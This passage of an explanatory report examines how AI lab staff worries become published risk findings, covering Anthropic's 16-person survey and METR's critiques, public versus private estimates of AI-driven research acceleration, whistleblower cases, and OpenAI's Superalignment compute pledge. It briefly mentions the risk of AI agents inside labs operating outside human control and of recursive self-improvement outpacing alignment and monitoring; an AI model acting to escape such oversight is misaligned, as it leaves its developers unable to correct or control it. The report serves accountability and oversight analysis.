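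These replies are better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than Coxon's posts alone. Hubinger and Marks had no resignation to justify, they lead teams working on the problem, and they had more to lose by annoying their employer. But the replies don't show that Anthropic's published findings about its current models are wrong. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Hubinger considers today's models low-risk. His 10% figure is about future systems, so he can hold that view and still fully agree with the company's latest risk report.

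The figure doesn't seem to depend on secret knowledge either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If employees were softening bad news as they passed it up, the most senior people would more likely be the most optimistic. But his remark is an impression, not a survey result, and it concerns the long-term danger of AI, which senior staff can read about for themselves. They still depend on their subordinates to tell them when a particular safeguard isn't working.

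### Twenty-two cases

AIWI has collected accounts like these, covering six cases with named insiders and 16 with anonymous ones. Kokotajlo's is the only named case about a company whose main business is building advanced AI. The other named insiders are Frances Haugen at Facebook, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla and Shane Jones at Microsoft. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and some change at the company followed in every case.

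The consequences for the six insiders varied widely. Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but still can't find work. Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, is apparently still employed there. Three of the six have founded organizations that work to hold AI companies to account.

The 22 cases don't show that speaking up usually works. AIWI chose them from more than 70 it reviewed, and an insider whom everybody ignored is unlikely to become a well-known case. It is also hard to tell whether the insider caused the change. AIWI writes that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53, but it also says on the same page that the direct link to policy is unknown.

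All 16 anonymous reports reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of them and Elon Musk's company xAI for five. Besides the shortened tests at OpenAI, several involve a gap between a public position and what insiders saw:

- xAI's safety organization had only two or three people for most of 2025.
- Stargate, a data-center program announced as a $500 billion commitment, had completed no data-center deals six months later.
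- Meta allegedly submitted a specially tuned model for benchmark tests instead of the one it offered to the public.

AIWI did not ask any of the companies to corroborate these accounts. It invited the named insiders to review their own case studies, so only they had a chance to correct them. AIWI drew on news reports, congressional records and company documents. The journalists will often have asked the company for a response, but readers have to go to the original article to find it. AIWI exists to encourage and support whistleblowers, so it has a reason to choose cases that reflect well on them.

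The number of cases per company doesn't measure how badly each one behaves. Journalists write more about OpenAI than about most AI companies, and more reporters with more contacts will produce more leaks. A company whose staff are too frightened to talk would not appear in the collection.

### Ten critics among 5,000 staff

Counting critics is no better as a guide to what a lab's employees think. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and ten of them have publicly warned that it isn't careful enough. Perhaps 5% of the staff are worried, and 4% of the worried people speak out. Or perhaps half the staff are worried, but they are so reluctant to talk that only 0.4% of them do:

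*5,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 10*

*5,000 × 0.50 × 0.004 = 10*

In both cases each employee has a 0.2% chance of being a public critic, so ten critics are as likely in one as in the other, and the same is true of five or thirty. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely before learning the count should still think so afterwards. The company can say that 99.8% of its staff have raised no public concern, and a critic can say that the ten speak for thousands, but the count supports neither side.

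The same problem affects trends. If the number of critics doubles in a year, worry may have doubled, or worried people may have become twice as willing to speak, perhaps because a new law protects them or because others went first. The problem is worse when comparing labs. If staff at one lab are ten times as willing to speak as staff at another, equal numbers of critics would mean that worry is ten times as common at the quieter lab. Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided resignations like Coxon's. This could easily have been mistaken for contentment among its staff, but the posts by Hubinger and Marks show that at least some of its senior people were very worried and had stayed.

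Even a small anonymous survey could quickly distinguish the two cases. Suppose an outsider picks 20 of the 5,000 employees at random, and eight say they are worried. If half the staff are worried, the chance of getting exactly eight is about 12%. If only 5% are, it is about 3 in a million, so the result would be roughly 45,000 times as likely in the first case.

That works only if people trust the survey. Suppose half the staff are worried, but nine in ten of them say they are fine because they suspect the company can trace their answers. Then 5% of the staff report being worried, the same result as if only 5% were worried and everyone answered honestly. Employees who know that their company has searched internal messages for leakers have some reason to be suspicious, so an outside organization would probably have to run the survey and keep the individual answers.

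Public statements by current staff can set a minimum for how many of them are worried. If 500 employees at the invented lab signed a letter saying they were worried, at least 10% of the staff would be worried, which rules out the 5% case. Real letters are harder to use this way. More than 1,300 people at several labs signed one in July 2026, but they asked for tools to slow AI development, which a person can want without thinking that their own employer is careless.

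Documents can make the number of critics irrelevant, except when the claim is about what "the staff" believe. If OpenAI tested one version of a model and released another, a single engineer with the test records can establish that, even if thousands of colleagues have never thought about it.

### Who gains from the story

On the forum Hacker News, most comments on Robinson's essay questioned his motives rather than his argument. One complained that a new "I left" essay appeared every two weeks, usually from someone whose stock options had vested. Elsewhere, a reader proposed that anyone who resigns from an AI company over conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Others defended OpenAI's critics, and one pointed out that needing money before you can afford to tell the truth doesn't make what you say false.

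The proposal is sensible, though the disclosures would be harder to interpret than its supporter probably expects. A critic who still owns the stock is speaking against their financial interest, which makes sincerity more likely. One who has sold it all has less to lose, which makes speaking easier but is no reason to think the claim untrue. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk most of his family's money is very strong evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show whether his forecasts are accurate.

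Past disputes and current jobs can distort a critic's account, as money can. Someone who lost an argument inside the company may remember it as clearer than it was, and a critic who now works in advocacy needs the problem to be serious. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone.

Outsiders can also read too much into a departure. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists safety leaders who left OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained explicitly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The list also includes John Schulman, who left for Anthropic and soon moved to a startup, and Lilian Weng, who joined the same startup. People change jobs for many reasons, so the number of departures alone doesn't show how many people left over safety concerns.

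The companies' motives are at least as strong. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning its own sale at more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Both therefore had reason to reassure investors, customers and regulators. Some Hacker News readers suspected that frightening talk about AI was marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful. A company can benefit from both reassurance and alarm by saying that AI in general could be catastrophic but that its own models are safe. Current employees usually own stock too, so even an honest internal survey would rely on people whose savings depend partly on the answer.

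A company also has an advantage over its critics because it holds the records and decides which to publish. It can quote a reassuring test result in a system card, but a former employee who quotes an alarming one may be breaching a contract. OpenAI could settle whether the models it tested in 2025 matched the ones it released by letting an outsider compare them, and the answer would not depend on trusting testers who might own company stock.

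## How staff estimates became published risk findings at Anthropic

Anthropic has twice let METR see internal material behind a published finding about automated AI research. The material included details of a staff survey for the February 2026 finding and a private version of the whole risk report for the August one. With METR's reviews, readers can trace an estimate from the people who made it to the sentence Anthropic published.

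### The survey of 16 employees

In February, Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain cutoffs on its tests, but Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those cutoffs. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the cutoff of 0.6. On a task about making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental setup, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its finding mainly on what its own staff thought.

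Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff, and deliberately didn't limit the sample to heavy users of the model. METR, which saw the questions, gives the survey's title as "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4, or AI Safety Level 4, was Anthropic's label for the level of risk beyond the threshold. Anthropic introduced the survey to staff as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4".

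The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff had to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through long tasks. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose it. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then messaged those five directly to clarify their views. It said several had given other answers that didn't seem to fit. For example, some had doubted the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or had said it sped up their own work very little.

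Anthropic wrote afterwards that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had "more pessimistic views upon reflection", meaning they now rated the model's abilities lower. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true but is Anthropic's interpretation.

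| Stage | What staff answered, or what Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 unlikely, 3 likely within three months, 2 already possible |
| After the direct messages | 15 unlikely, 1 no direct answer |
| System card | The first answers and an account of the messages, but "0 of 16" in the main summary |
| Risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |

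### METR's criticisms

METR thought the answer options were far too coarse. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance of automating entry-level research within three months at 40%, they would all have chosen the lowest option, and Anthropic could have published the same sentence. A 40% chance would not be reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

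METR also thought the wording might have influenced staff. The title and opening line told them what Anthropic hoped to rule in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", a phrase that could have anchored their answers, much as a customer's figure shifted the software professionals' estimates. METR was already sceptical of such surveys because of its trial with developers.

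Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the survey in the risk report. This made the staff's doubts sound a little stronger than they were, because a model that can't do a job with modest improvements might still do it with large ones.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic asked whether the model could completely replace a researcher. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without doing so. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become dangerously fast even with people still choosing what to work on.

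METR also worried about the direct messages, because people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of what they and Anthropic wrote.

METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of METR's own tests of the model and the months of public use that followed. It would probably have disagreed if the risk report had been its only evidence.

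In the original version of its review, METR treated the miscounted answer as a significant issue and proposed an accurate sentence saying that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) said it expected the public text to match the updated review in content, though not word for word.

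### How much 16 answers can show

Five of the 16 employees (31%) first said that the replacement was likely or already possible. If the 16 were a random sample of the technical staff, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would have first said so is about 14% to 56%.

The published result is less precise than "none" suggests, too. If 17% of the technical staff believed that the model could do the job, the chance of picking 16 people who all didn't would still be about one in 20:

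*0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05*

Even a genuine result of 0 out of 16 is consistent with a true rate of up to 17%. With the missing answer removed, the result is 0 out of 15, and the limit rises to 18%. The miscount barely changes the statistics, but it makes the sentence inaccurate, because "none" covers everyone in the survey.

These percentages describe how many employees held an opinion, not how likely the opinion was to be right. Anthropic hadn't decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It said only that it would broadly expect many, across most or all parts of the company. Under that rule, it could have published the original split of 11 to 5 and still argued that the model fell short of the threshold.

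The follow-up messages may have made the count more accurate. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees really believe a model can do the job, and that one person in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite of the intended answer:

*positive answers: 18 believers + 8 who misread the question = 26*

*negative answers: 72 doubters + 2 who misread the question = 74*

Checking only the positive answers can make a survey more accurate but still bias it downward. Here, it lowers the count from 26 to 18, when the true figure is 20. Checking everyone would give exactly 20.

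That assumes people answer the second question honestly. If the four employees who changed their answers had all really believed in the model, and each had a 50% chance of backing down when questioned, all four would have backed down only about 6% of the time. For all four to back down half the time, each would have needed about an 84% chance of doing so. This treats the four conversations as independent, which is doubtful if the same person sent similar messages to all of them. But several of the five had also given inconsistent answers, so confusion about the question seems a better explanation than pressure.

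### Careless summary or softening?

Anthropic had published the five answers in a section of the system card, and in the risk report it referred readers to that section. In the card it also called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and admitted it was in a "gray zone".

Anthropic also had fairly little to gain by avoiding the threshold. Crossing it would have required a security standard that already applied to Opus 4.6 and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic had already decided to publish such an argument for Opus 4.6, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult judgment about the model's abilities.

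The problems METR found with the survey all made the model look less capable or the evidence look stronger. This pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a reviewer checking a claim of low risk will mostly look for reasons the risk might be higher. Anthropic also made some cautious choices, such as testing several versions of the model and counting the highest scores.

The language also became more confident from one document to the next. Anthropic wrote of a "gray zone" in the system card. In the main text of its risk report, the model was "not at (or very close to)" fully automating research, and in the executive summary it was "far from" doing so. Part of the reason is that the system card was about replacing one entry-level researcher, while the summary was about automating everything that research requires. Both statements could be true, but someone who read only the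 summary would not have known how close a call Anthropic thought the entry-level question was.

The risk report left out one awkward answer and a few qualifications, most likely because people wanted a clear sentence, not because they meant to deceive. Managers do the same when they summarise an engineer's warning. Still, a reader who had only the risk report would have thought that the staff agreed from the start.

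### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By July 2026 Anthropic had changed its threshold to one based on how fast AI is improving. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the new threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing that research.

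Anthropic calls this a "potential early warning", not proof that the danger has arrived. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the far more extreme scenario that Anthropic worries about most, in which AI research compounds until models improve in a year by as much as they would from a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power.

The August report covered models that existed on July 15. Anthropic could rely less on staff opinion because it had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Staff were also becoming more impressed. Mowshowitz reports that a substantial number of engineers thought AI might be able to replace junior employees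 within several months.

Neither CoBench nor those opinions could settle whether progress had doubled. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had become too capable for its best tests.

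The private version was less certain about the factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

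An invented example shows how much the public wording left out. Suppose Anthropic's best estimate was 1.95, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was at least 2 would be about 43%. If the company thought its estimate was a little high and lowered it to 1.85, the chance would still be about 31%. Few readers of "not yet" would guess that the company saw a roughly one-in-three chance of being wrong.

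METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". This view was close to what Anthropic had written privately and noticeably different from what Anthropic had written publicly.

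### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

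The public part of the case relies heavily on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR fitted one trend to models from before October 2025 and another to later ones, including some that Anthropic never released. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

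Anthropic had also published some estimates of its own between August and November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites two from its system cards, which can be compared with the others:

| Estimate | How much faster than before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's private risk report, August | Just below 2 times, with more than 2 plausible |
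| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for October | About 2 times |

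These figures show that an estimate near 2 was reasonable, and that nobody could be confident whether the true value was above or below 2. They don't all measure the same thing or refer to the same month, so the October estimate can't show that Anthropic was wrong in July.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have gone looking for a dramatic result. The data from unreleased models mattered, because someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have thought there had been a single jump. In February, Anthropic had reported with low confidence that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. METR now dates the faster pace from October 2025, so Anthropic would have had only four months of data in which to detect it.

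### Would twice as fast have crossed the threshold?

Part of the disagreement may come from the threshold itself. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this was a tentative estimate and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress was twice as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to:

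*1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times*

Someone who thinks AI has to cause the entire doubling could therefore accept METR's figures and say that Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thought Anthropic had reached it. She required only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and METR thought AI was the main cause.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, and METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025. This comparison would overstate the acceleration if that was a slow period for Anthropic, and understate it if AI was already helping a good deal by 2025.

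Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Voters could presumably see one another's reactions, which makes anchoring likely, and the median answer in the February survey was only twice as fast, though for an older model.

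Cotra argues that the 12 might still be consistent with METR's result. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so to double the total, methods might have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their own labour, their labour has to increase by the square of the improvement in methods:

*2² = 4 times, to 3² = 9 times*

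She raises this to roughly 10 because good ideas get harder to find, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the faster pace. Her figure is close to 12, but her assumptions are rough and she says the answer could be much higher or lower. Her reasoning still shows why an employee could honestly report working ten times as fast while the company honestly reported less than a doubling. A journalist who compared the two figures would seem to have found an enormous gap between staff and management, but the figures measure different things.

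### Why the public version was more confident

The company's private report already included the doubt, so the August gap was not between pessimistic engineers and optimistic executives, and the mum effect can't explain why the public didn't hear about it. Any softening happened after the warning had reached the final text.

There are innocent explanations. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, so the public sentence accurately reported its best guess. The measurement was also very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic may also have worried about helping competitors, the reason it gave for its redactions in METR's November study.

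Secrecy would be a good reason to leave out the exact estimate and the data behind it, but a much weaker reason to leave out the uncertainty. Writing that the acceleration was "close to 2 and possibly above it" would have revealed hardly anything a competitor could use.

Anthropic also had some incentive to stay below 2. According to Mowshowitz, it planned to complete several security and monitoring projects by the time its models reached the threshold. If the models had already reached it in July, any unfinished projects would have been late. No published evidence shows that the incentive influenced the wording, but it is a reason to state the uncertainty.

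Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote in response to METR in November that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His statement resembles the private August report more than the public one. A few days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

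The August wording was probably more misleading than the February sentence, although the February sentence contained an error. In February, a careful reader could find the five dissenting answers in another public document. In August, the company's doubt appeared only in the private version, and the public learned of it almost 12 weeks later, through METR. In both cases, Anthropic's public risk reports sounded more certain than the evidence its own staff had collected, though neither case shows that anyone there published something they believed to be false.

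### Other labs

METR has examined other labs too, but mostly to answer different questions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist" when METR tested GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. They are useful support for a readiness claim, but they are what OpenAI told METR and don't show what individual employees thought.

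Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study in early 2026. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), is about the danger that AI agents inside these companies could start operating outside human control. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The study shows that several labs will let outsiders look at sensitive internal evidence, but it wasn't meant to trace how staff opinions became published findings.

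The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is still the insiders' accounts of shortened testing, which the company disputes. An anonymous tester's memory of a rushed launch is much harder to check than a survey with 16 responses and known wording.

Anthropic published the 11-to-5 split itself, gave METR the survey questions and the private risk report, and let METR publish its criticisms. If another lab had run the same survey and published only that its model was safe, nobody outside would have known that five people had initially disagreed. This episode therefore does not show that Anthropic softens its findings more than other labs do.

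## Whether promised dates for safety work can be believed

Outsiders need a lab's cooperation to check a risk finding, but not to check whether the lab met a deadline, as long as it has said what would count as finishing. The best-known dated promise about AI safety comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), which set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI started a Superalignment team to lead the work, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike.

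The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't formally missed it. But the company dissolved the team after ten months, and enough is known to judge how credible the date was.

### What OpenAI promised

The four-year date was a target. OpenAI called it "incredibly ambitious", wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed" and gave no probability. It also made a commitment, which was to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years. (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

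Leike explained the date three weeks later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said the team had wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable, and a solution that would arrive in time even if AI progressed very fast. So the date depended on when the world might need the research as well as how long the research would take.

Leike also worked backwards from the deadline. By July 2026, the team should have mostly finished an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do this research about as well as a person. By July 2025, it should already have known which techniques would make such a system trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering work. If AI models weren't capable enough by then, the project could take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were ready and the team had still failed, Leike said, "we have to tell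 the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

The computing pledge was harder to interpret. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source said nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. Many people also took it to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, although the words "to date" in the pledge rule that out.

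The differences are large. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled annually, for a total of 1,500 units over the four years:

*5% of the 2023 capacity each year: 5 × 4 = 20 units, or 1.3% of the total*

*20% of the 2023 capacity each year: 20 × 4 = 80 units, or 5.3% of the total*

*20% of all capacity: 0.2 × 1,500 = 300 units*

### What the team received

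Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew its computing power from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and leadership routinely refused its requests for more. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

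The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

They said the vice-president of research delivered the refusals and the chief technology officer helped make the decisions. If they are right, these executives knew the team wasn't getting what it asked for, so softened reporting can't explain the gap between the public goal and the team's situation. The public found out in May 2024, when Leike resigned and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying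 company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

OpenAI may not have broken the literal pledge, since it could still have been planning to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year. That would have been plausible, because it meant to run the automated researcher on vast amounts of compute once it existed. But Leike's plan put the hardest research in the first two years, and a source told Kahn that the shortage was already holding back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team ended before its second year, when OpenAI reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members, so any pledged computing power not yet provided would have to go to someone else.

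### How the pledge changed

In the summer of 2024, five senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asking what steps it was taking to keep its 20% promise or, if it wasn't going to keep it, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He didn't say how much it had devoted so far. Altman then posted that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

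Altman's version has some basis in the original 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, which it described as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If "safety efforts" includes that existing work, OpenAI could keep the 2024 version of the promise without devoting any more computing power to aligning superintelligence.

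By September 2026, two months after Leike's date for the automated alignment researcher, OpenAI had ten months left to meet its July 2027 target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledged that the company didn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same day that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes both. Hubinger has said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence either. OpenAI now looks very unlikely to meet its target.

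### The teams that came after

Someone must still be accountable for a four-year promise in its fourth year, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety staff. Miles Brundage led a team on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), which ended when he left in October 2024. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which describes the team as Superalignment's successor.

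In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the reorganization of the alignment teams was messy. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

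Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would involve safety teams earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team that reports to a research executive has less power to delay a product. Safety staff who join a project early may prevent problems they would otherwise find in the final week before launch, but they may also find it harder to stop a launch their own boss wants. Gizmodo notes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster.

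Chen, a senior executive, gave more useful evidence about dates in a memo to his own staff. He wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

Shorter release cycles can delay long-term research even if nobody decides to cut it. Suppose a safety team has 40 people, and each release needs 240 person-weeks of testing and other safety work:

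| Time between releases | Person-weeks available | Left for research |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 480 | 240 (50%) |
| 8 weeks | 320 | 80 (25%) |
| 6 weeks | 240 | 0 |

If the team planned to finish a research project in two years with a release every 12 weeks, the project would take four years with a release every eight weeks. With a release every six weeks, the research would stop because testing would take up all the team's time. Hiring more people or automating the tests could prevent this. Otherwise, the team will probably delay the research rather than a launch, because the launch has a fixed date.

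### The research intern

OpenAI has so far done better at meeting its dates for making AI more capable. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), an Engadget article republished by Ammon News, reports that OpenAI says it has met the first goal and that Altman called the two goals the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI announced them alongside a $1.4 trillion computing plan, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

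On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition is fairly easy to satisfy because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they also failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference, which means running a finished model. These figures are consistent with OpenAI's claim, but much lower figures would be too.

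The agents still made real progress. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in OpenAI's research organization.

### Why safety dates and capability dates miss differently

Researchers can measure capability in many ways, including from outside the labs. METR regularly tests public models on skills relevant to AI research, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this testing is getting harder. Researchers have no agreed way to tell when alignment research is finished. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it was solved. But Leike told AXRP that researchers didn't even agree on what good alignment research was.

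He had ideas for measuring progress. Someone could plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work, show people either the sound version or the flawed one, and record how often they caught the flaw with and without an AI assistant. Catching 80% of flaws with the assistant instead of 50% without it would be progress, but it wouldn't show whether 80% was enough for a system much smarter than the people checking it.

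Without agreed criteria for finishing, a safety project can run late indefinitely, or a lab can declare it finished too early. Leike worried about a lab declaring it too early. He imagined a company losing a billion dollars for every week it waited on a model that was probably aligned, while a few experts still had doubts. The experts could keep asking for another week, but they couldn't say what result would settle the matter.

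Money and competition also tend to keep capability projects on schedule. A lab whose models fall behind loses customers, and the whole industry can see it. Hardly any customers would notice if an alignment project were a year late. Capability work can therefore arrive on time, or even early, while the safety work meant to go with it is late.

OpenAI's safety plan also depended on its capability plan, because the automated researcher was supposed to do much of the alignment work. Leike's timetable left a year between mostly finishing that system and solving the whole problem. If OpenAI gets its automated researcher in March 2028, as it now intends, and the last stage still takes a year, it would solve the problem in March 2029, 20 months late. That assumes the system is trustworthy when it arrives. It would presumably also speed up capability research during that year, so the company might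 need the solution sooner.

The comparison is a little unfair to safety work. Altman announced the intern goal only 11 months before its deadline, when OpenAI could already see what its agents could do, whereas OpenAI set the Superalignment goal four years ahead. March 2028 will be a better test. Capability teams suffer from the planning fallacy too, and safety teams can finish early. Anthropic succeeded early at finding holes in its safeguards, a task that AI could automate and that had a fairly clear definition of success. Whether success is clearly defined probably matters more to a date's credibility than whether the work is about safety.

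### How to read a safety date

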